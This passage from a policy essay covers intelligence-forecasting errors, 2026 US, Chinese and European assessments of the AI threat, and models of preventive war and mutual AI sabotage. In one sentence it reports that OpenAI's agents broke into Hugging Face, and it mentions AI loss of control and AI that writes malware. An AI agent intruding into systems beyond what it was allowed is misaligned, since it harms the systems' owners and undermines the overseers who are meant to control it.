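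Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He was defending his former colleagues' work, but the Backfire numbers do not depend on his opinion. An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, was less critical of Team B. It agreed that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet thinking, but called it far too simplistic to say they had consistently underestimated Soviet aims. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments.

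The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) finds that the technical panels helped because both sides conceded points in discussion. It finds that the panel on objectives contributed less because its members all came from one part of the spectrum of opinion and the agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate them. Senator Gary Hart thought the exercise was a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to choose sceptics, and that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap.

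Moynihan is right that critics who share the official view will not find its weaknesses. But a team picked because the last estimates were too low is likely to produce high ones, so its forecast should not simply replace the official one. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee judged the procedures without asking who was right about the Soviet Union. Nobody could have fully answered that question in 1978, which is a reason to record such forecasts and check them later.

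People also disagree about how much Team B mattered. Garthoff thinks it had little direct effect on the estimates, whereas *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) says Team B's conclusions influenced what the agencies wrote about Soviet intentions.

### Iraq

American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, inspectors found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly by an electromagnetic method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Analysts had not been looking for this method because they considered it obsolete.

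In October 2002 the agencies made the opposite mistake. Most of them judged that Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no active nuclear programme and no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons after 1991 but kept poor records of doing so. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* adds that Iraq was deliberately vague about its weapons in order to deter Iran, and that it had deceived nuclear inspectors in the past. Its failure to prove it had disarmed therefore looked like more deception. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no revived nuclear programme, but this did little to change the American assessment.

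Under the threshold rule, the choice of response mattered as much as the estimate. Suppose an Iraqi bomb would do 20 units of harm, continued inspections 1 and a war 12, and that either inspections or war would remove the danger. The threshold is then 5 per cent for inspections and 60 per cent for war. An official who saw a 40 per cent chance of a weapons programme would have had good reason to keep inspecting but not to invade.

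### Why did the estimates go wrong?

All these governments hid their programmes, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons, and analysts filled the gaps in their evidence with assumptions. They judged the Soviet bomb by the American timetable, the missile gap by American ideas about what missiles were for, and Iraq by its past behaviour. More evidence would have helped in most cases, but the Bitterfeld reports show that analysts can have the right evidence and still reject it.

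Analysts also inferred intentions from capabilities. The Soviet Union could have built hundreds of ICBMs by 1961, and a large force would have been useful to it, so they concluded that it was probably building one. In the mid-1960s they instead assumed that Soviet leaders intended to have only a deterrent, which made their forecasts too low.

The errors have alternated between too high and too low. Americans overestimated the German bomb project, underestimated the Soviet bomb, overestimated Soviet ICBMs in 1960 and underestimated them a few years later. Team B then overestimated Soviet forces, and the agencies underestimated Iraq's weapons programs and then overestimated them. If each error were equally likely to be high or low, seven in a row would alternate only about one time in 64. This suggests analysts overcorrect after a mistake.

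The calculation is weaker than it looks, because historians did not pick these seven cases at random, and the underestimate of medium-range missiles doesn't fit the pattern. But two of the links are well supported. The President's advisers proposed Team B because they thought earlier estimates had been too low, and analysts were reluctant to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt in 2002 because they remembered 1991. An agency can reduce the risk of overcorrecting by asking what caused the last error. After the Soviet bomb, for example, the right correction was to stop relying on the geological surveys, not to raise every estimate of Soviet weapons.

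### Are the famous failures typical?

Correct intelligence estimates do not lead to public inquiries, as Alex Bollfrass, a researcher on nuclear security, points out in Good Authority. He compared how well American, British and German agencies tracked foreign nuclear programmes. He calculates that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong about half the time. Underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, so the overestimate of Iraq in 2002 was a major exception.

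A high success rate doesn't necessarily show skill. Most countries never build nuclear weapons, so an analyst who always predicted "no bomb" would often be right. Individual predictions can also be hard to grade. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years, and India tested a device five years and four months later. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* points out that this prediction was literally correct. It was still of little use to a minister who wanted to know whether to worry about an Indian bomb.

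The same study cites earlier research that found a tendency to overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons, so the ten-to-one ratio is not settled. The study's cases, India and Argentina, suggest that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. American and Chinese officials who already believe they are in an AI race may therefore be inclined to exaggerate.

### How far do these lessons apply to AI?

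The Soviet atomic bomb is the closest parallel to AI. American analysts thought that controlling uranium and equipment would hold back the Soviet Union, but they underestimated what it could do with low-grade ore. Those who expected chip controls to hold back China made a similar mistake before DeepSeek released R1.

In other ways AI is easier to assess. A government can test published models, and it can check its forecasts quickly because developers release new models often. An analyst who predicts the test scores of every major Chinese model could check dozens of forecasts within a year, enough to show whether outcomes she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Her record would not cover secret models, though.

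Good information about AI also goes out of date faster than good information about missiles. Once American analysts knew in September 1961 how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had, they could forecast the number for mid-1963 fairly well, because launch sites take a long time to build. Knowing exactly what a rival's models can do today would help much less in predicting what they will be able to do in two years, or even in six months.

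Inferring plans from what would be useful to a state is riskier when private companies own the technology, because a company may build a large data centre simply to serve its customers. Companies also have reasons to influence the estimate. An American AI company that warns of Chinese progress may be right, but it could gain contracts or lighter regulation from the warning, much as the Air Force gained from fears of a missile gap. A Chinese company may exaggerate what its models can do in order to attract investors, as Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength to impress Americans.

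Bollfrass found that agencies did worst on large, complex programmes and on those that relied heavily on imports. China's AI industry is large and complex, and it still uses many foreign chips. He also found that estimates were better where international inspectors monitored civilian nuclear plants, because the inspectors' presence made undeclared work harder to hide, even though they checked only declared sites. No international agency inspects AI laboratories in this way.

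## How do the United States, China and Europe judge the AI threat now?

American, Chinese and European officials all describe AI as a possible danger, but they worry about different dangers. The American government publishes a formal threat assessment every year. Chinese and European views are harder to determine, because officials mostly reveal them through speeches, rules and budgets.

### One page on AI

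The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), a group of 18 agencies and offices, devotes about a page of its March 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment* to AI. The agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and say that China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. They say China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships help it spread AI quickly at home and abroad. They also note that armed forces have used AI to help choose targets in recent wars, and that it could help design weapons, carry out cyberattacks and make drones more independent.

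The agencies mention loss of control only briefly. They write that humans must keep control of the machines, and that engineers need to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before armed forces and spies use such systems widely. They don't discuss how people might lose control or how likely that is.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) had no chapter on AI. The agencies arranged that edition by adversary, so AI came up mainly as something Russia or China used. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies mentioned Russian deepfakes and Russia's use of AI against drones, and said China wanted to be the most influential AI power by 2030. Although the technology changed a great deal over the following year, the agencies' judgement about 2030 stayed almost the same.

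In 2024 intelligence leaders warned Congress that AI could make it easier to interfere in elections, but Defense One found no meaningful mention of this in the 2026 assessment or at the Senate hearing on it. That same week, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, was still warning that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Republicans and the Trump administration had dismantled many efforts against misinformation since 2024, so politics probably influenced which threats the American agencies chose to discuss.

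### What the agencies did not assess

The AI page gives no estimate of the chance that China or anyone else will suddenly pull far ahead. It also leaves out AGI, the size of the American lead and how AI might affect nuclear deterrence. The agencies were more specific about two other technologies in the same document.

| | AI | Quantum computers | Missiles that can reach the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
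| Danger point | None given | A machine that can break current encryption | Ability to strike American territory |
| Present position | China is the most capable competitor | No country has built such a machine | More than 3,000 missiles |
| Outlook | China aims to lead by 2030 | Timing unclear | More than 16,000 by 2035 |

The agencies expect early developers of quantum computers to gain an "extraordinary technological advantage". They could have set a similar danger point for AI, such as a system that finds most of a country's missile submarines or does AI research without human help. The AI page doesn't use "probably" or "almost certainly", which intelligence analysts use to express likelihood, though both are common in the passages on missiles and Taiwan. Unlike the missile forecast, which anyone will be able to check in nine years, the description of AI as a defining technology can't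 be disproved.

The agencies have some excuses. They focus mainly on the coming year, although their missile forecast runs to 2035. They may say more in the classified briefings they offer policymakers. They also stopped collecting information for the assessment on 14 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

A more serious omission is that the agencies do not consider whether China might fear that American AI could make the United States readier to attack in a crisis. They think Chinese officials probably have that fear about Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and they use the term "security dilemma" when they discuss American satellites. On AI, they say only that the American lead is driving other powers to build their own industries.

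### The CIA briefs the companies

On 8 December the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA was sharing some top-secret intelligence with leading American AI companies to help them stay ahead of China. The *Post* cited one current and two former officials (summarised in Stan, *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, 2026). A new CIA unit tells the firms where China's AI work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are trying to steal. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and one of Elon Musk's companies, but the *Post* could not confirm which firms take part or how detailed the briefings are.

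Intelligence agencies routinely warn companies about spies, but telling them where a foreign competitor is struggling is more unusual. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes a *Post* passage describing an apparent break with a long-standing policy against giving American firms foreign trade secrets for commercial advantage. The change suggests that some officials now regard American AI companies' lead as a matter of national security in itself.

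The briefings could also make American judgements less reliable. AI companies are an important source of evidence about Chinese models, so if a company repeats a CIA warning to Congress, it may look like independent confirmation. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese lab has made a breakthrough. The CIA then gives her a report that she would be three times as likely to receive if the lab had made the breakthrough as if it hadn't. This should raise her estimate to about 43 per cent. A second, independent report of the same strength should raise it to about 69 per cent. But if the second report comes from an executive who is repeating a CIA briefing, her estimate should stay at about 43 per cent.

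Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said the next day that China was gravely concerned. She accused American intelligence agencies of treating competition as a security issue and of stealing trade secrets, according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026). American officials make the same complaint about China.

### Congress hears a louder alarm

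In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, urged lawmakers to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The proposal made two assumptions that do not appear on the intelligence agencies' AI page: that reaching AGI first would bring a very large advantage, and that China might otherwise get there first.

Two House committees have since investigated a slower danger, American companies' reliance on Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the findings on 20 November 2026. The committees also examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, as the House Select Committee on China explains in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They cite Airbnb,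 DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, as examples of firms using Chinese models.

In their foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairmen compare these models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A congressional committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. Their comparison illustrates well how a now-or-later dilemma goes wrong, though they chose cases in which they think the warning was right.

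The chairmen have some evidence that China wants this dependence. The State Council, China's cabinet, has ordered work on open-source AI that will be influential abroad. According to the chairmen, scholars at a state academy describe a strategy of exporting cheap technology and making users dependent on it. But academics do not set government policy, and most software companies also try to make it hard for customers to leave.

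The chairmen also worry about hacking. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial firms, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Such a ban could reduce dependence, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model. The chairmen's proposals to share threat information and strengthen defences look more useful against hackers.

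The chairmen's claim that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity is weaker than it sounds. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is hardly different from six, and Epoch AI put the same Chinese model six to seven months behind. A better argument would have been that even a six-month lead gives little safety, because the follower will have any dangerous capability half a year after the leader.

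### How China sees American AI

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 with a speech that compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and called it a new engine of economic growth (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He said AI must always remain under human control, and the American agencies had said much the same in March. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but American chip controls are the obvious target.

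Xi was speaking to foreign guests, so his speech is better evidence of how China wants to be seen than of what it fears. Mao Ning was a little more direct in December when she warned against seeking "absolute advantage and technological monopoly". This comes close to accusing the United States of wanting a decisive strategic advantage, although she was talking about trade and did not mention weapons.

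China also seems to fear what American models can already do. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing because such models could aid cyberattacks, and that Chinese companies are trying to develop their own versions. Washington could easily see those efforts as preparations for attack, which is a simple form of the security dilemma.

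Chinese military writers have followed American AI closely since at least 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Elsa Kania, who studied these writers for CNAS, reported in 2017 that they saw the match as a sign of what AI could do for command decisions in war. Some Chinese military researchers read AlphaGo as an achievement of the American state, although it was made by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

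That reading was mistaken in 2016 but would be more reasonable now. If the *Post* is right, the CIA gives some of the leading firms secret intelligence to keep them ahead of China, and the Pentagon buys several firms' models. A Chinese analyst has good reason to count those models among the American state's resources. The analyst would still be wrong to assume that the government controls what the firms build, since it has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic over how officials may use the company's products.

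China's export controls are better evidence of its fears than its speeches. On 16 October two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), they want to ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. The commerce ministry said one reason for the controls was the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself.

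Three months after Xi complained about stretching the idea of national security, Chinese analysts told the state-run Global Times that the proposed export controls were necessary to protect it. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. The draft is fairly narrow. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites, and technology already published as open source would be exempt. Even so, the draft suggests that China now sees itself as a country with technology to protect, as well as one that others deny technology. The analysts say that China used to rely on imported technology but now also exports its own, so it has more to lose from leaks.

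### Is China racing to AGI?

The 2030 target that American agencies repeat every year comes from a plan China's State Council published in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by that date. The plan appeared years before large language models led governments to take AGI seriously, so the target does not necessarily mean that China wants to build AGI first.

Those who think China is racing can point to its companies, since a government can pay for much of a race without announcing one. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of going on to superintelligence. The House chairmen write that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

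Those who doubt that China is racing to AGI point to what its government asks for. Xi's four proposals in Shanghai did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and he promoted the AI Plus Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The American agencies also stress China's adoption of AI. Even the House chairmen describe America as "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" and Beijing as closing the gap by stealing. Copying rivals' models is a poor way to reach AGI first, though it helps a country stay close behind.

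Both sides may be right, because Chinese companies could be trying to build AGI while their government cares more about using AI in factories and hospitals. The government's priorities could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was near, or that the United States was about to get it. The commission proposed an American crash programme to win a race to AGI, but such a programme might persuade Chinese leaders of this and so start the race.

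The best evidence of whether China is putting AGI first would be how it allocates its scarce chips. A government that wanted AGI above all would probably concentrate them in one or two laboratories, while one that wanted adoption would spread them among many users. Another sign would be a decision to stop releasing its best models. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. But a government that only feared hackers or foreign copying might do the same. The public evidence shows China working hard to stay near the American frontier, with little sign of a state crash programme for AGI.

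### Europe's dependence

The EU's treaties leave each member state responsible for its own national security, and the Union has no spy agency to investigate rivals' AI. Its main judgement about dangerous AI is in a product law, the AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An accompanying code of practice asks developers to assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

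The EU therefore treats loss of control more seriously on paper than the American agencies do, but as something that might go wrong with a company's product. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it was not written for judging whether a rival state is about to gain a dangerous lead.

Such a lead could harm Europe even if an ally held it. When the US government ordered Anthropic this year to cut off foreigners from its two most capable models, European users had no equally capable European model. They could have used a Chinese open-weight model, but that would have exposed them to the dependence the House chairmen describe. A European threat assessment would have to consider the risk that an ally might withhold access, as well as threats from enemies.

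RAND's study of Europe and the geopolitics of AGI argues that Europe needs a preparedness plan. The plan would have to settle who judges whether AGI is close and what European governments would do if they lost access to the best models. Britain, which is outside the EU, has gone further on the first question because its AI Security Institute tests American and Chinese models itself.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced an effort to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. These would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign computing services, though most of the chips would probably still be American designs. Europe also has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American firms need those chips as much as Chinese firms do.

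### Who gains from the alarm?

China has long accused the United States of exaggerating. StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S* (2025) reports that when the 2025 assessment came out, Liu Pengyu, spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington, said Americans had "hyped up" the China threat to preserve their military dominance. China gains from this argument because a less worried United States would sell it more chips.

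Some evidence suggests that companies use the threat for their own ends. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI firms' freedom to train models on copyrighted material, warning that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had such data and American ones did not. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the Manhattan Project proposal, also advised Palantir, which sells AI software to the US armed forces. The House chairmen consulted frontier AI developers, and they cite findings on Z.ai from one of its American competitors. If Congress bars Chinese models from government work, American developers will face less competition there.

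Spy agencies have interests too, because helping to win an AI race gives them a new mission, and new missions tend to bring money and staff.

But some companies gain if officials worry less. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and companies such as Airbnb save money by using Chinese models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to cut their initial costs. The intelligence agencies do not seem to have exaggerated the threat much. They gave AI about a page, listed crime, drugs and migration among their top concerns, and cautioned readers against thinking that every problem directly threatens the United States.

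A motive to exaggerate also doesn't make a claim false. Findings from a British government institute and Z.ai's own published scores support the claim that Chinese models have become good at hacking. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is racing to AGI. If American companies and officials have exaggerated the threat, they have probably exaggerated China's intentions more than its capability.

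### What spending and controls imply

Governments give something up when they spend money or impose controls, so these actions usually reveal more about their beliefs than their statements do. By this measure, the US government does not yet behave as if it were in a race for survival. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, which would be roughly $120 billion today. The four military contracts that leading AI firms won in 2025 are worth at most $800 million in total, less than 1 per cent of that. This rough comparison leaves out other federal programmes and any secret spending. Private investors are also paying for enormous data centres already, so the government may see no need to.

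American chip controls are inconsistent. The United States restricts China's access to its best chips, which makes sense if Chinese AI is a strategic threat, but it has also allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there. One explanation is that the Commerce Department, the CIA and Congress judge the threat differently and each act on their own view. Another is that the president treats chips as something to trade for Chinese concessions. In either case, a foreign government could not infer a single American judgement of the threat from these decisions.

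China's actions are easier to reconcile. It gives away models that are already public, protects technology connected with defence and spends heavily to replace American chips. These actions are consistent both with a government that fears American pressure but still wants foreign customers and with one that plans to make other countries dependent on it. Chinese export rules are therefore unlikely to settle the argument in Washington over China's motives.

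European export controls may reflect an American judgement of the threat more than a European one. The Dutch government keeps ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China largely because the United States pressed it to. That decision has probably done more to slow Chinese AI than anything the EU itself has done.

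## When does a perceived AI threat lead a state to strike first?

A government that feels threatened by a rival's AI has many options short of attacking. It can speed up its own work, steal the rival's, look for allies, bargain, or put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

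A preventive attack aims to keep a rival from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack aims to stop an attack that seems imminent. Most of the AI-related attacks people worry about are preventive, because the attacker would fear weapons that its rival had not yet built.

Wars are puzzling if leaders are rational, because fighting destroys things that both sides value. Two states could usually do better by agreeing on roughly the division that a war would have produced. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies James Fearon's two main explanations of why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements. They may disagree about who would win, because each hides its weaknesses, or they may see a good bargain but not trust each other to keep it. Rival AI programmes are hard to observe, so the first problem is serious, but the second could cause a war even if both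 sides had perfect intelligence about each other.

### Powell's declining state

Robert Powell explained in 2006 how a shift in power can lead to war between states that know everything about each other's strength and aims. Patell and Guest treat his article as the standard account. A two-period version of his argument is enough to show how this happens.

Two states are competing for a prize, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in each period. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war now, and a smaller chance p' after power has shifted. War costs it c, and whoever wins keeps the prize in both periods. Its choices are worth:

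Strike now = 2p − c

Wait = at most 1 + max(p' − c, 0)

The 1 is the whole prize, which is the most the rising state can concede in the first period. In the second period, it has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, p' − c, or nothing if fighting would be worse than giving in.

Suppose p is 0.8, p' is 0.1 and c is 0.1. Striking is worth 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5 and waiting is worth at most 1, so the declining state strikes. If c is 0.8 instead, striking is worth 0.8, so the state waits.

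In the first case, both states would prefer a deal. If the rising state also loses 0.1 from war, it can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from fighting. It could promise the declining state the whole prize now and 0.6 of it later, for a total of 1.6, and keep 0.4 for itself. But after the shift, the declining state could gain nothing by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 0.6. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks, even though its rival may have no hostile plans.

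Leaders cannot be certain that power will shift. If it doesn't, the declining state can still get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in the second period. If the probability of a shift is q, waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.7 × (1 − q), so striking is better only if q is more than about 29 per cent. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for other costs of war.

| Cost of war | Value of striking | Chance of a shift needed to justify striking |
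|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | about 29 per cent |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 40 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | about 67 per cent |
| 0.6 or more | 1.0 or less | Striking is never better |

Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10 per cent. In the case shown in the first row of the table, if a rival was sure to develop superintelligence alone, a government would strike if it agreed with Delaney and wait if it agreed with the reader.

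### What the example leaves out

Two periods are too few to represent an advantage that might last indefinitely. Suppose the winner keeps the prize for ten periods and power still shifts after the first. Even with a war cost of 0.8, striking is now worth 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 and waiting is worth at most 1.1. War would have to cost more than 7 for waiting to be better. A nuclear war could easily cost that much, but a leader might expect a limited strike not to lead to one.

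The example also assumes that victory is final, but an attack on data centres would leave the rival with its government, most of its researchers and a strong motive to retaliate. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq built a secret enrichment programme that inspectors found in 1991. A strike that only delays the shift is worth much less than 2p − c.

Powell's argument also treats each state as a single careful decision-maker, but real leaders quarrel with their advisers and may not agree on any of these numbers. The declining state may be able to reduce the shift in power, for example by stealing the rival's model, which would raise p' and make waiting more attractive.

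### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to follow something like Powell's logic, though they think sabotage would usually come before war. They argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's bid for AI dominance would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it. Other states would therefore disable the project, such as by secretly spoiling a training run or physically damaging a data centre. Knowing this, no state would make such a bid. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return.

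MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a policy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so governments should make the temptation less dangerous. It recommends that rivals discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on steps between mild interference and serious damage, and let each other verify what their AI projects are doing. It also advises against protecting data centres so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation.

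#### Where is the red line?

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone knows what a nuclear attack is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also counts a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for deterrence, and its *Refining MAIM* finds that the MAIM proposal does not yet meet those conditions.

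Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the proposal does draw a red line, at AI research carried out entirely by AI. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

A whole country notices when its power grid fails, but research by AI is harder to detect because it happens inside a laboratory and increases gradually. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI was already speeding up the company's progress, and it would be hard for a foreign agency to tell when the research no longer depended on people. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that the step from automated research to superintelligence could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years,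 and that inspections could support earlier red lines if the step were faster.

#### Would the threat work?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that sabotage might not deter a determined state, because stopping voluntarily would leave it about as badly off as being stopped. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and giving up at 0, and successful sabotage would waste equipment worth 10. Even if sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, trying has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, so the state tries. Sabotage would need to succeed more than about 91 per cent of the time to deter it.

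Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful anyway. The racing state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated mild sabotage, it would also reveal how hostile it was. Slowing a race and learning about the rival are real benefits, but they are much less than a standoff in which nobody dares to compete for dominance.

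Analysts also disagree about whether states could carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they could, because enormous data centres are hard to put underground, most labs have lax security and chip supply chains are fragile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state might need to hit only a few of those targets while frontier training depends on a few large sites, but Mazarr's objection will become stronger if training spreads across more sites.

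Another difficulty is that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI. The early, mild sabotage meant as a warning might therefore reach a company that treats it as an ordinary hacking problem, although IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects Washington to take a more active role if China begins sabotaging these companies.

#### Would it be stable?

Mazarr thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. Under MAIM, he expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and to misread what it sees.

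Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, because fast progress and poor intelligence about rivals would make states nervous with or without a doctrine. They concede that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing from the leader in AI. They are right that the fear comes before the doctrine, but a doctrine can still make things worse if it leads armed forces to prepare attacks in peacetime and persuades political leaders that sabotage is a normal form of competition.

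They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation and instead liken MAIM to the American effort to hold back Iran's nuclear programme by force. The Iran comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because China and the United States could respond with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) supports the prediction more than the policy. Its simplest model of the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as the spread of AI weapons.

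### Which attacks are most likely?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied the political pressures that AGI might create, leaving aside the question of when it might arrive. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework from the report that RAND later published. Each has a rough counterpart in Powell's argument:

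| Variable | Counterpart in the two-period example |
|---|---|
| Character of the expected shift in power | The fall from p to p' |
| Effectiveness of preventive strategies | The chance p of winning now |
| Cost of those strategies | c |
| Belief that conflict with the rival is inevitable | Whether the rival would use its later strength to take the prize |

The last variable improves on the two-period example, in which the rising state always takes everything it can, so the declining state has no reason to ask what its rival is like. Most states do not attack every neighbour that is growing faster, partly because they don't expect all of them to turn hostile. For this variable, Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands as well as armed conflict, since a stronger rival might get what it wants without a war.

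A RAND study analysed three scenarios for preventive attack and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Most writers on MAIM stress a different danger. Patell and Guest, for example, worry that China might attack the United States before the United States gained a decisive advantage. The RAND finding implies that if the United States did get AGI first, it could become the more likely attacker.

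Powell's variables suggest why. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and has seen some of what it can do, so it has less doubt that a rival's success would matter. It may also be able to use its AI to attack more effectively or to defend itself against retaliation. A state without AGI has to decide based on guesses, and it would be attacking a rival that might be about to become much stronger.

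No state has had AGI, so these conclusions come from reasoning about scenarios. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949 without an attack on the Soviet Union. One case cannot show that such attacks are unlikely, but it is consistent with the judgement that even a state with a monopoly would probably not strike first.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking a huge risk when they can't tell how large or close the danger is. In the two-period example, a leader who moved from complete ignorance to a 40 per cent estimate would become more willing to strike, while one who moved from certainty to a 20 per cent estimate would become less willing.

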